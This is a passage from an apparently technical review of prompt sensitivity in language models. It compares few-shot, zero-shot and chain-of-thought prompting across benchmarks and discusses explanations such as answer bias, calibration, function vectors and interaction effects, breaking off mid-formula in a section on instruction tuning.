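Adding examples to the prompt usually improves accuracy in text classification. In *TextReasoningBench*, Guo, Zhang and Qin (2026) tested nine models on five datasets. They tested two of the models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and the much smaller Qwen3-8B, both with and without four examples in the prompt. The table shows how many points of accuracy the examples added.

| Dataset | GPT-5.2, direct | GPT-5.2, chain-of-thought | Qwen3-8B, direct | Qwen3-8B, chain-of-thought |
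|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (topic of a news item) | +0.8 | +1.7 | +7.5 | +0.9 |
| TREC-QC (kind of answer a question wants) | +0.6 | +1.0 | −3.0 | +8.1 |
| SST-2 (positive or negative opinion) | +1.5 | +1.0 | +1.7 | +2.1 |
| SemEval-2018 (irony) | +1.4 | +3.6 | +12.6 | +11.7 |
| iSarcasmEval (sarcasm) | +1.1 | +3.1 | +11.9 | +13.6 |

GPT-5.2 gained a little on every task, although it already scored between 83% and 95% without examples and had less room to improve. Qwen3-8B gained more than 10 points on irony and sarcasm with either kind of prompt. In their text, Guo and colleagues report such changes as a percentage of the starting score, which makes gains on low scores look larger. They also focus on macro-F1, which weights every category equally. Qwen3-8B's macro-F1 on TREC-QC fell by 3.5 points, or 4.3% of its starting score.

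Guo and colleagues suggest that on TREC-QC, Qwen may have relied too heavily on the four examples. However, examples raised its accuracy there by 8 points when it reasoned first. So the effect of examples can depend on whether the prompt also asks for reasoning, and a result from one case may not apply to the other.

Examples help much less on maths when a model writes out its reasoning. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested instruction-tuned models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Ministral families on GSM8K and MATH. Every prompt asked the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box, so they compared zero-shot with few-shot chain-of-thought prompts.

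On GSM8K, zero-shot prompts beat few-shot prompts once Cheng and colleagues changed the scoring software to read the boxed answer. The software had been taking the last number in each reply, which without examples was often not the boxed answer, so few-shot prompts had appeared to do better. They then tried seven ways of choosing eight examples. With recent strong models, few-shot accuracy was mostly equal to or below zero-shot accuracy. They attribute the exceptions, which were small, to chance. Examples written by the stronger models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-Max worked better than ordinary ones but rarely beat using no examples.

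Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, found larger losses. They tested Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mathstral, which Mistral tuned for mathematical reasoning, on the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K. Their few-shot prompts contained between one and 16 examples, which were either worked solutions from the dataset or correct solutions that the model had written to the training problems. The table gives the best result for each kind of prompt.

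| Prompt | Mathstral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | 83.8% | 88.6% | 67.3% |
| The problem and "Let's think step by step" | 86.1% | 90.9% | 81.4% |
| Examples from the dataset | 74.2% | 87.6% | 80.3% |
| The model's own examples, written without the cue | 83.6% | 89.6% | 77.7% |
| The model's own examples, written with the cue | 85.5% | 91.6% | 84.4% |

Mathstral lost nearly 10 points when the prompt included examples from the dataset, even though developers commonly report results from this kind of prompt when they release a model. Qwen's loss is less certain, because the paper's text gives its best few-shot score as 83.4%, but the results include 87.6%, only 1 point below its score with the problem alone. Llama was the exception, gaining 13 points with examples from the dataset and slightly more with the single sentence "Let's think step by step".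 With only the problem, it sometimes gave an answer first and a justification afterwards.

### Guidance and distraction

Pushkin and colleagues explain these results as a trade-off. Worked examples guide a model towards step-by-step reasoning, which helps if it would otherwise answer at once. But they also distract it, because it has to imitate an unfamiliar style, follow a particular answer format and deal with text about other problems. A model that already reasons step by step gains little from the guidance but is still distracted.

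If an unfamiliar style is part of the problem, a model should lose less accuracy when the examples are in its own style. Mathstral's results fit this. It scored at most 74.2% with eight examples from the dataset and 83.3% with eight it had written itself, close to its 83.8% with none. Llama, which gained most from guidance, did worse with its own examples than with the dataset's unless it had written them with the cue, probably because the solutions it wrote without the cue were poor examples of reasoning.

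Examples from the dataset may distract a model, or they may teach it to reason too briefly, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations. A model that copies short solutions does less computation before it answers. Cheng and colleagues similarly suspected that examples led Ministral-8B to follow oversimplified reasoning. Comparing long and short examples in the same style would help distinguish the two explanations.

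Cheng and colleagues argue instead that examples don't help strong models because the models largely ignore them. When they replaced half the words in the examples with "XXX", or shuffled all the words, the accuracy of Qwen2.5 models usually changed little. This seems to conflict with the results of Pushkin and colleagues, since examples that a model ignores can't distract it. The prompts may explain the difference. Every prompt that Cheng and colleagues tested included instructions on how to reason and where to put the answer, so the models didn't need examples to show them. In some of Pushkin and colleagues' few-shot prompts, the examples were the only indication of the expected format.

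Those prompts also show how easily better formatting can look like learning. With one example from the dataset, Qwen scored 3.0% under a rule that looked for a number after the dataset's answer marker, because 96.5% of its replies contained no valid answer in that form. When the researchers instead asked the model to state the final number from the same solutions, it scored 86.9%. As the number of examples rose from one to 16, the score under the strict rule rose to 81.1%, while the other score fell slightly, to 84.5%. The examples taught Qwen where to put its answer without improving its arithmetic.

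### Does it help to ask for reasoning?

Guo and colleagues used no examples in their main experiments, so the results show the effect of reasoning alone. On the sarcasm dataset, the four small models' accuracies with direct prompting were 28.6% for Gemma-3-4B, 32.1% for Qwen3-8B, 55.5% for GPT-4o-mini and 77.5% for Llama-3.1-8B. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, all four scored between 50% and 59%. Reasoning raised Qwen's accuracy by more than 26 points and lowered Llama's by 21. With only two possible labels, a score near 30% suggests that a model strongly favours the wrong one. Reasoning seems to have weakened that preference in Qwen and Gemma.

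Guo and colleagues conclude that reasoning is more useful for subjective tasks, such as detecting irony, than for objective ones, such as sorting news by topic. Their results with small models only partly support this. On two tasks that the paper defines as objective, reasoning changed the accuracy of all four models by between 1 and 6 points, raising it on news topics and lowering it on TREC-QC.

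The effect of reasoning also varied among larger models. On irony, it raised DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy from 71.6% to 76.5% but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 79.3% to 74.8%. GPT-5.2's accuracy changed by no more than 1.3 points on any dataset.

More elaborate strategies produced larger gains and losses. In "tree of thoughts", the model explores several partial lines of reasoning and keeps the most promising. This strategy lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on news topics from 83.1% to 49.2%, but raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on sarcasm from 32.1% to 80.3%, the best result of any small model on that dataset.

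Reasoning even tends to lower scores on one kind of logical task. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Kirkpatrick and Sterken, 2025) tested 28 models on inferences from general statements that allow exceptions, such as "Birds fly". A person who hears that Tweety is a bird can reasonably conclude that Tweety flies, and withdraw the conclusion on learning that Tweety is a penguin. Each question asked whether such a conclusion could be drawn "defeasibly", meaning subject to later correction, and the direct prompt allowed only "yes" or "no".

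Few-shot prompts modestly improved some models, but chain-of-thought prompts often made performance much worse. Among models that scored above 75% with the zero-shot direct prompt, Kirkpatrick and Sterken report a mean accuracy drop of 11.14% with chain-of-thought prompts. If that figure is relative to the original score rather than in percentage points, the drop is still roughly 8 to 11 points for these models. The standard deviation was 15.74%, larger than the mean drop, so the effect varied widely across models.

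Selecting models for high direct scores makes a later drop more likely, because some of those scores will be high partly by luck. But the researchers tested about 20 patterns of inference with 20 versions of each, too many for luck to explain a drop of this size. They also found that most models either confused defeasible inference with strict deduction or read "Birds fly" as "All birds fly". Writing out the reasoning may push a model further towards strict deduction, which is the wrong standard for this task.

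Reasoning can help a lot on ordinary science questions if the prompt actually allows it. Manik and Wang reran four models on 500 ARC-Challenge questions and let them write up to four short steps before giving the answer letter on a final line. The table gives average accuracy.

| Rule for the reply | Cue only | Cue and examples |
|---|---|---|
| A single letter | 57.9% | 63.8% |
| Short reasoning, then a letter | 89.3% | 82.3% |

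Allowing reasoning also reversed the order of the two strategies. Adding examples raised the score by 6 points under the single-letter rule but lowered it by 7 when reasoning was allowed. A different answer extractor, applied to the same single-letter replies, gave 72.9% for the cue alone and 69.6% with examples. So examples seem to have led under that rule because they made the answers easier to extract, much as they did for Qwen on GSM8K.

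### How much of the reordering is noise?

Error counts from Cheng and colleagues give a rough idea of how large a gap between two prompts' scores needs to be to show that one prompt is better. They tested Llama-3.1-8B on the 1,319 questions in GSM8K, with no examples and with eight. It got 91 questions wrong both times, 92 wrong only without examples and 91 wrong only with them. Although the two scores differ by only one question, 183 answers (14%) changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

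McNemar's test, a common test for such paired results, uses only the questions whose answers were correct under one prompt but not the other. It tests whether these questions split more unevenly between the two prompts than coin tosses would. If n questions changed in this way, one prompt must have about 1.96√n more correct answers than the other to reach the usual 5% significance level. For 183 changed questions, that is about 27 answers, or 2 points of accuracy. If 14% of questions also changed on smaller tests, the threshold would be about 3.3 points with 500 questions, 4.7 with 238 and 5.2 with 200. On harder tasks more answers probably change, which would raise these thresholds.

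By this standard, the results of Krazius and colleagues are good evidence that examples help on some tasks, but poor evidence that zero-shot prompting is better on others. On 200 fixed test questions per task, few-shot prompting beat zero-shot prompting by 6 or 7 points on arithmetic, logical fallacies and fact checking. A reversal would require reliable differences in both directions, but few-shot prompting trailed by only 1.5 points on BoolQ (three questions) and 0.5 on Social IQA (one question).

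Krazius and colleagues found no significant differences in McNemar tests, but they compared only the best and second-best results on each dataset, which often came from the same method. On Navigate, for instance, they compared 300 fixed examples with 100 and with 200. They did not test the 11.5-point gap between zero-shot prompting and retrieved examples on arithmetic, so the lack of significance is weak evidence about whether the strategies differ.

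At least one reversal is unlikely to be due to chance. In Manik and Wang's results, adding the cue and examples to the zero-shot prompt lowered the larger Gemma's accuracy by 11.3 points on 238 GSM8K questions and raised it by 9.6 points on 500 TruthfulQA questions. Both differences are at least twice the rough threshold, though a tight token limit may have caused part of the loss on GSM8K.

Their overall winner is much less secure. They combined the four benchmarks into a weighted score, which put the larger Gemma with the zero-shot prompt first at 77.6% and the smaller Gemma with examples second at 75.8%. To test whether the lead depended on the choice of questions, they drew 1,000 random subsets from their larger question sets, and the same combination won in 926 of them. But a permutation test, which estimates how often randomly swapping the two combinations' results would produce a gap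 this large, gave a p-value of 0.21, or 0.85 after correction for the number of comparisons.

These results seem to conflict because they measure different things. On three benchmarks, each subset contained nearly half of the available questions, and on MATH every subset contained the same questions. The subsets therefore resembled one another more than new tests would, so a small lead in the full set was likely to reappear in most of them. The permutation test is the better guide to whether the lead would hold on new questions, and its result suggests that the lead might not.

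Scores can be unstable for reasons other than chance in the choice of questions. Verma's shuffling of five examples showed that order alone can change accuracy a lot, so a few-shot score from a single set of examples can be unrepresentative. Pushkin and colleagues averaged their results over ten random draws, which makes Mathstral's loss more convincing. Format also matters. Sclar and colleagues found a median spread of 7.5 points between formats, which is larger than many of the gaps between strategies here, and most of these comparisons tried only one wording per strategy. Guo and colleagues repeated each test five times and usually found a standard deviation below 1 point, but this measures only how much the model's replies to a fixed prompt vary.

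Mistakes in the set-up can badly distort a comparison of prompting strategies. In Manik and Wang's original TruthfulQA data, the correct answer was A for every question, and Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning scored at least 99.6% with all three strategies. After Manik and Wang shuffled the options, the model scored 10.0% with the zero-shot prompt, 5.4% with the cue and 0.6% with the cue and examples.

Strict scoring can also hide a difference between strategies. On ARC-Challenge, Phi-4-Reasoning scored 30.3%, 29.4% and 27.7% with the same three prompts under strict scoring. A more lenient search for the answer in the same replies gave 84.9%, 81.9% and 45.8%.

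### Patterns by type of model and task

Worked examples help weaker models most, but the weaker models are not always the smaller ones. After correcting the scoring, Cheng and colleagues found that examples clearly improved the mathematical reasoning of the older Llama-2-7B and Qwen-7B and the recent but much smaller Llama-3.2-1B. The newer Qwen2.5-1.5B did best without examples, though it is less than a quarter the size of the two older models. Cheng and colleagues think that recent models were trained on so many worked solutions that a few more in the prompt add nothing. The Qwen3 models don't fit this pattern neatly. With Manik and Wang's prompts, Qwen3-8B scored 27.7% on MATH with the cue alone and 63.9% with examples, though much of that gain may come from formatting or the length of its replies.

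Examples also seem to help more when they convey something the question leaves out, such as what counts as sarcasm in a particular dataset. This would explain why they produce large gains on irony and sarcasm but none on BoolQ, where the passage contains the information the model needs. Examples may also help in maths, but mainly when a model can't write out its working. They improved GPT-4o-mini's score on Elementary Math QA, where it had to answer at once, but did not help strong models on GSM8K, where the models wrote out their working.

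Asking a model to reason helps most when the task needs several steps and the model wouldn't otherwise write them out. In Pushkin and colleagues' experiments, "Let's think step by step" added 14 points for Llama-3.1-8B but only 2.3 each for Mathstral and Qwen2.5-7B, which usually reasoned without being asked. The same request can lower accuracy when a task depends on a quick judgement about categories, as it did for small models on TREC-QC, or on tolerance for exceptions, as it did for many strong models on default reasoning.

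The choice of strategy tends to matter less for the strongest models, at least in classification. GPT-5.2's accuracy on news topics stayed between 86.5% and 88.0% across all seven strategies that Guo and colleagues tried, which ranged from direct answers to long chains of reasoning. Its accuracy on sarcasm varied more, from 81.0% to 87.4%, with the direct prompt near the bottom. The main exception is the default-reasoning results, where the large average drop occurred among the models that had done best with a direct prompt.

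## Why does the same question in another form get a different answer?

Researchers have proposed several explanations for prompt sensitivity. Most address why one model's score varies between prompts, but fewer can explain why few-shot prompting works better than zero-shot on one task and worse on another.

### Biases towards certain answers

A prompt can push a model towards one answer whatever the question is. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace et al., 2021) documented this in GPT-2 and three sizes of GPT-3, mostly on classification tasks where it compared the probabilities of the possible labels. On SST-2, the smallest GPT-3's accuracy ranged from 54.3% to 93.4% depending on the order of the four examples in the prompt. With two examples, swapping them cut accuracy from 88.5% to 51.3%.

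Zhao and colleagues traced this to three biases. GPT-3 tended to predict the label that appeared most often in the examples. It also favoured the label of the last examples, and could do so even when most examples had a different label. After three positive reviews followed by a negative one, it called nearly 90% of new reviews negative. It also favoured words common in ordinary text. When it sorted encyclopedia entries into 14 equally frequent classes, it predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

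Changing the prompt's form usually shifts all the predictions in one direction. With one SST-2 prompt, GPT-3 labelled too many reviews "Positive". When Zhao and colleagues required a probability of 0.68 for that label instead of 0.5, accuracy reached 94%. The model had separated good reviews from bad ones, but the 0.5 cut-off was too low.

Their remedy, contextual calibration, estimates the shift without labelled data. The researcher replaces the question with text that has no content, such as "N/A", and records the probability of each label. For a real question, the researcher then divides each label's probability by its probability for "N/A" and picks the label with the highest result. The adjusted scores are q = Wp, where p lists the label probabilities and W is a diagonal matrix whose diagonal entries are one over the "N/A" probabilities.

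The invented numbers below are for the review "The plot drags", with the same examples in two different orders.

| | Order 1 | Order 2 |
|---|---|---|
| "N/A": Positive, Negative | 0.70, 0.30 | 0.40, 0.60 |
| Review: Positive, Negative | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.30, 0.70 |
| Answer without calibration | Positive | Negative |
| Calibrated score for Positive | 0.60 ÷ 0.70 = 0.86 | 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75 |
| Calibrated score for Negative | 0.40 ÷ 0.30 = 1.33 | 0.70 ÷ 0.60 = 1.17 |
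| Answer with calibration | Negative | Negative |

With two labels, calibration amounts to moving the cut-off for "Positive" from 0.5 to whatever "N/A" scored, here 0.70 or 0.40.

If a shift of this kind causes the instability, calibration should remove it, and sometimes it nearly did. On news topics with four examples, calibration raised the largest GPT-3's average accuracy from 61.0% to 85.9% and reduced the standard deviation across different sets of examples from 10.9 points to 1.3. But on TREC's question types, the smallest GPT-3's standard deviation rose from 11.5 points to 13.2. The correction also depends on which empty input is used. In one SST-2 test, accuracy was 66.5% without calibration, 69.1% when the empty input was "the", and 79.4% when it was "the man."

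Later results are similarly mixed. *Prototypical Calibration for Few-shot Learning of Language Models* (2022) compared contextual calibration with a newer method on the open model BLOOM. With four examples, contextual calibration raised average accuracy from 71.7% to 75.9%, and the newer method raised it to 78.5%. But contextual calibration lowered accuracy by a point or two on some tasks. It also adjusts only the first token of an answer, so it can't be applied directly to chain-of-thought prompts.

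Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, found that changing the order of examples in a prompt could move accuracy from near-record levels to guessing, even in the largest models of the time. An order that worked well for one model did not carry over to another. A shared preference for the most recent label would not by itself predict this. They chose good orders without extra labelled data by having the model generate its own test inputs and then measuring how spread out its predictions on them were (their entropy).

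*Order Matters* (2025) aimed to separate the effect of example order from the effect of which examples are in the prompt. It found that order still matters and that universally good orders are hard to identify. Verma's shuffling test on Qwen3-8B shows that the problem persists in a model newer than GPT-3, but it does not show that recency is still the cause.

### What the examples supply

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) concluded that the examples in a prompt help mainly by showing the set of possible labels, the kind of text to expect and the overall format. When they replaced the correct answers in the examples with random labels, performance on classification and multiple-choice tasks barely fell across 12 models, including GPT-3. Their conclusion fits Qwen2.5-7B's results on GSM8K, where examples improved the format of its answers but not its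 arithmetic.

But the pairing does matter when the model can't infer it any other way. In Su and colleagues' Banking77 test, for instance, Llama-3.1-8B could match the coded topics only by learning from the pairing. In sentiment classification, by contrast, a model can already recognize a positive review. The examples only need to show that the expected answers are "Positive" and "Negative", and random labels do that just as well.

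Examples in the prompt can also supply a procedure. In *Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?*, Yin and Wang (2025) built an artificial task in which letters have numerical values and some depend on others. For example, B might always equal A plus 1, and C might always equal B minus 2. They trained small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) on short fragments of these chains, mixed with irrelevant letters that had random values. They then tested whether the models could write out a complete chain, which no training sequence contained.

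With no examples, the transformers calculated the next value correctly if they were given the right letter, but they almost never produced the right sequence of letters. One worked example of a complete chain fixed most of this, because the model could copy the order of the letters and fill in new values. More examples didn't help or made results slightly worse. So in this task the model already had the knowledge, and the example supplied the order in which to use it. It is an open question whether the same happens in large models trained on ordinary text, but it would explain why one worked solution sometimes helps a great deal while seven more add little.

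### Do instructions and examples set up the same task inside the model?

"Map a country to its capital: Egypt" and "Japan: Tokyo, Chile: Santiago, Egypt:" are two ways to ask for Egypt's capital. If both prompts put the model into the same internal state, the choice between them shouldn't matter much. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues looked for such a state in Llama and OLMo models of up to 8 billion parameters, using about 50 simple tasks (*Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, 2025).

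The researchers used function vectors, which are lists of numbers that summarise a task. A transformer contains hundreds of attention heads, components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. To make a function vector from examples, the researchers first ran prompts that the model answered correctly and averaged each head's output at the last token. Then they shuffled the answers in the examples, pairing Japan with Santiago, for instance, so that the prompt no longer showed the task. One head at a time, they replaced the head's output with its earlier average and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. The function vector is the sum of the averages for the 20 heads with the largest effects.

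Adding this vector to the model's internal state while it reads a different prompt makes it perform the task. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) summarizes this research and says the injected vector can "partially recover" what the examples do. The method also qualifies the random-label result, because it works only if shuffling the answers removes information the model was using.

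Davidson and colleagues adapted the method to instructions, replacing the real instruction with unrelated text instead of shuffling answers. In the best models, the resulting vectors raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% on prompts with neither instructions nor examples. But these vectors came mostly from different heads than the vectors for examples. The top 20 heads for instructions and the top 20 for examples had 7 in common in the 3-billion-parameter Llama models and 4 in the 8-billion ones. Two random sets of 20 would share fewer than one on average, so the mechanisms partly overlap.

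Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding either alone, which would help explain why combining an instruction with examples works well. Part of that gain may come from the stronger intervention, since adding the same vector twice did about as well in some models.

Training also affects the two mechanisms differently. Example vectors worked in every OLMo model, including the base model. Instruction vectors worked less well in the base model, improved after supervised fine-tuning and again after DPO, and changed little in the final reinforcement learning stage. Davidson and colleagues say they can't rule out a common representation that function vectors do not detect. They also left out several classification tasks in which a short instruction did not convey the answer format.

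The wording of an instruction can also steer a model toward particular answers. In *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) gave three small models the same pairs of sentences and varied whether the prompt drew attention to agreement, contradiction or missing information. They report measurable shifts in the labels the models chose, and in the evidence the models picked in a separate fact-checking task. Emphasis is a plausible explanation for the effect of wording, but it does little to explain why a colon or a capital letter would matter.

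### Small changes to the prompt as movements in space

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, offer a more general account that covers punctuation as well as wording. Inside the model, each prompt becomes a hidden state, a long list of numbers that changes from layer to layer. Two prompts with the same meaning are then two points in a space, and the question is how much the output can change between them. For small distances, a first-order Taylor expansion gives an estimate by treating the function as a straight line:

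log π(y | h₁) − log π(y | h₀) ≈ ∇log π(y | h₀) · Δh

Here h₀ and h₁ are the hidden states of the two prompts, y is a possible next token (usually the correct answer), and π(y | h) is the probability the model gives it. Δh is h₁ − h₀, the movement from one prompt to the other. The gradient, ∇log π(y | h₀), records how quickly the log probability changes as each number in the hidden state changes. (The gradient used in training is a different one, taken with respect to the model's weights, and it can conflict between templates.)

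The product on the right can't exceed the length of the gradient times the length of the movement, which gives an upper bound:

|log π(y | h₁) − log π(y | h₀)| ≤ ‖∇log π(y | h₀)‖ × ‖Δh‖

Suppose the gradient has length 0.1 and the two hidden states are 20 apart. The answer's log probability can then differ by at most 2, so the answer could be up to e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely under one prompt as under the other. If the model moved equivalent prompts closer together from layer to layer, this bound would shrink.

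Liu and Chu found the opposite in 11 models of up to 4 billion parameters. In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance between equivalent prompts grew from almost zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank, but not enough to stop the bound from rising. They contrast this with an image classifier, which pulled pictures of the same kind of object together through most of its layers. Within each family of models, a higher bound went with a higher score on PromptSensiScore, an existing measure of how often a model's answers change between right and wrong across prompts.

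The account predicts that edits which move the hidden state further are more likely to change the answer. Typos usually moved it furthest, followed by stray spaces and punctuation, then paraphrases. Extensive reordering moved it further than slight reordering. The paper's main text and appendix contradict each other on whether reordering or replacing single words has the larger effect.

The mathematics is weaker support than it looks. A high bound allows a large change in the output but doesn't cause one. The straight-line estimate is also reliable only for small movements, and the main finding is that the movements are large, so the inequality isn't guaranteed to hold. Distance may also be a poor measure, because two long vectors can be far apart while differing little relative to their length. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues,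 2026) measured the final hidden states of the base Qwen3-8B under different templates. The states were about 34 apart but pointed in almost exactly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.995. Liu and Chu removed the effect of length for the image classifier but apparently not for the language models.

They also tested whether the distance between the two prompts' hidden states causes the difference in log probability. At a chosen layer, they replaced one prompt's hidden state with the other's and let the model continue. In Qwen1.5-4B, the average difference in log probability fell from 2.49 to 1.66 when they made the swap a quarter of the way through the network, and to 0.73 at three-quarters. The drop from 2.49 to 0.73 means that a twelvefold difference in probability shrank to a twofold one. But the gap was bound to shrink with later swaps, because fewer layers remained in which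 the two runs could diverge. The experiment confirms that the difference passes through the hidden state, but doesn't show where it comes from.

In most of the models, the template explained more of the variation in the next token's raw score than the question did. This doesn't necessarily mean that the template changed the models' answers. Several of the twelve templates neither end with "Answer:" nor ask for a letter, and such a template can lower the scores of all the option letters together without changing which one is highest.

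### Splitting an output into interactions

Qin and colleagues look inside the output instead, asking which combinations of words produced it. They convert the probability p of the correct answer into a score, v = log(p / (1 − p)), and recompute it with different words hidden behind a mask token. The interaction effect of a set of words S is whatever the full set contributes beyond its smaller parts:

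I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |S′|) v(S′), summed over every subset S′ of S

Here |S| is the number of words in S, and v(S′) is the score when only the words in S′ are visible. For example, "green hand" is an idiom for a beginner. Suppose the score for the meaning "beginner" is 0 with both words hidden, 0.2 with only "green" visible, 0.1 with only "hand" and 1.5 with both. The interaction between the two words is then 1.5 − 0.2 − 0.1 + 0 = 1.2. Adding all the effects to the score for the fully masked text gives the model's score exactly. Qin and colleagues also include "or" interactions, which count if any of the words is visible, and find that the largest 3–5% of effects reproduce the output closely.

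One study analyses the words in the question and options and treats the template as background, to see how changing the template affects the same content. In one example, a model had to say which animal does not lay eggs. It answered correctly when the heading was "Answers" but wrongly when it was "ANSWERS". The joint effect of "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, but the joint effect of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06. With the new heading, the model had essentially stopped combining the negation with the right option.

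When the answer changed between templates, about half of the important interactions reversed sign. Most of the important interactions were unstable even when the answer stayed the same, presumably because many of the changes cancelled out.

To compare models, Qin and colleagues average the relative change over all important interactions. This index is 0 if nothing changes, 1 if every effect triples or falls to a third, and 2 if every effect changes sign. Across 50 open models on ARC, it ranged from 1.27 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.75 for the base Mistral-7B. These values are high partly because the formula gives any change of sign the maximum of 2, even if the effect ends up barely below zero. Still, models with a higher index also changed their answers more often.

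Qin and colleagues identify four factors that lower the index.

Tuned models had a lower index than their base versions in 14 of 15 pairs. For Llama-3-8B, it fell from 1.66 to 1.47 after tuning. Qin and colleagues attribute the decrease to supervised fine-tuning, but they compared released chat and instruct models, and developers often apply preference training to these as well.

Larger models were usually less sensitive than smaller ones in the same family. For the base Llama-2 models, the sensitivity index fell from 1.72 at 7 billion parameters to 1.63 at 13 billion and 1.51 at 70 billion, but for OLMo-2 it stayed at about 1.63 from 7 to 32 billion. Accuracy can still vary widely between formats when the index is lower, as FormatSpread found even in the largest Llama-2.

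Architecture was the third factor. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token through only some parts of the network, called experts, whereas a dense model uses the whole network. Qin and colleagues compared four pairs of models with similar numbers of active parameters, and the mixture-of-experts model was more sensitive in all four. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses 3 billion parameters for each token, had a sensitivity score of 1.64, compared with 1.57 for the dense Qwen3-4B. They suggest that a different template may send the same question to different experts, but they did not test this.

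Adding examples to the prompt lowered the index in every model tested. In most, the first example produced the largest drop. Qin and colleagues take this to mean that one example is enough to establish the task, after which the model can ignore superficial features of the template. The set-up may exaggerate the drop. Qin and colleagues used the two templates that had differed most without examples, and a difference chosen for being the largest tends to be smaller when measured again. The prompts with examples also began with an instruction to give only the letter, which the original templates lacked.

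The drop is compatible with earlier findings that examples don't remove format sensitivity, because Sclar and colleagues compared one example with five and so missed the steepest part of the drop, between zero examples and one.

All four factors mainly stabilised interactions among a few words, which were already the most stable, and left interactions among many words unstable. Qin and colleagues call this a common mechanism, but it is closer to a description of where the improvement occurs, because it doesn't explain why tuning or an extra example would have that effect.

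### Which accounts explain a change in the order of strategies?

An explanation of why one strategy overtakes another must predict which prompt will score higher, and answer bias can do this for direct prompts. A single example has only one label, and GPT-3 often repeated it, so one-shot prompts could do worse than zero-shot ones. If this bias is the reason, one-shot prompts should do better than zero-shot ones after calibration. The table shows the five tasks on which the smallest GPT-3 lost accuracy when Zhao and colleagues added one example.

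| Task | Zero-shot → one-shot | The same, with calibration |
|---|---|---|
| DBPedia (encyclopedia topics) | 36.0% → 25.9% | 38.7% → 61.6% |
| MIT Movies (finding the director's name) | 46.3% → 42.0% | 47.0% → 53.5% |
| AG News (news topics) | 44.7% → 33.0% | 63.2% → 59.6% |
| TREC (kinds of question) | 31.0% → 24.3% | 38.8% → 36.8% |
| CB (whether one text implies another) | 44.6% → 33.8% | 50.0% → 33.0% |

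Calibration reversed the order on two tasks, narrowed the gap on two and widened it on CB. Zhao and colleagues describe the result more favourably, saying that calibration removed three of four drops, but they count SST-2 as one of the four, and these results show a gain there. Bias towards certain answers can therefore determine which strategy performs better, though it didn't explain every case even in GPT-3.

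Explanations of what examples supply also predict how the prompting strategies should rank. Few-shot prompts should score higher than prompts without examples when the examples contain something the model lacks, such as arbitrary labels, an answer format or the sequence of steps. Otherwise, examples should help little, and if they also distract the model, few-shot prompts should score lower. The function-vector results suggest why the ranking might also differ between models. Training that strengthens the response to instructions could raise zero-shot scores more than few-shot ones, but Davidson and colleagues did not test whether it changes which strategy scores highest.

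The Taylor-expansion account explains only why scores vary. Its bound limits the size of a change but not its direction, so it can't predict which of two prompts will do better. It is also least reliable for comparing prompting strategies, because a prompt with eight worked solutions differs greatly from one with none.

The interaction index has no direction either, but the drop from zero to one example can affect rankings indirectly. If zero-shot scores depend more on the template than few-shot scores do, changing the template can move the zero-shot score past the few-shot score, which hardly changes.

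## Do instruction tuning and preference training make a model less sensitive?

Released chat models tend to be less sensitive than their base models. Qin and colleagues compared 15 pairs and found a lower sensitivity index for the tuned model in 14 of them. But researchers who tune a base model themselves and compare it before and after often find that it has become more sensitive. The studies also test different changes to the prompt. Qin and colleagues changed only the template around a question, while the largest set of controlled runs included typos and paraphrases of open-ended requests. Tuning seems to make models less sensitive to changes in the template but more sensitive to changes in wording.

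### Released base and chat models

An early comparison gave mixed results. In *The language of prompting*, Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2023) tested Meta's OPT and its instruction-tuned version, OPT-IML. They wrote 550 zero-shot prompts that differed in grammar or vocabulary, such as "Do you find this movie review positive?" and "Might you find this movie review positive?" The table shows the lowest and highest average accuracy among their groups of prompts for the 30-billion-parameter models. CB and RTE both test whether one text implies another.

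| Dataset | OPT | OPT-IML | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 64.3% to 87.4% | 91.1% to 93.2% | 50% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 67.0% to 84.0% | 71.3% to 96.2% | 50% |
| CB | 46.0% to 67.8% | 68.6% to 80.1% | 33.3% |
| RTE | 49.0% to 53.4% | 68.0% to 74.4% | 50% |

The tuned model varied far less than the base model on SST-2 and about half as much on CB. On IMDB it varied more, even though it had been trained on that dataset. On RTE, the base model appears to vary less only because it was guessing with every prompt. Leidinger and colleagues conclude that tuning reduces the variation but does not eliminate it. The range they cite for IMDB, 85% to 92%, leaves out prompts phrased as statements (71.3%) and prompts in the past or future tense (96%).

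Good prompts didn't transfer reliably between tasks after tuning either. With its best IMDB prompt, the smaller OPT-IML scored 97.6% on IMDB but barely beat chance on SST-2, although both datasets consist of film reviews.

*POSIX* covers more recent models, using its index of how much a response's probability changes between equivalent prompts. For N equivalent prompts x₁ to x_N, and the model's responses y₁ to y_N, the index is

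ψ = 1/(N(N − 1)) × Σᵢ Σⱼ (1/Lⱼ) × |log P(yⱼ | xᵢ) − log P(yⱼ | xⱼ)|

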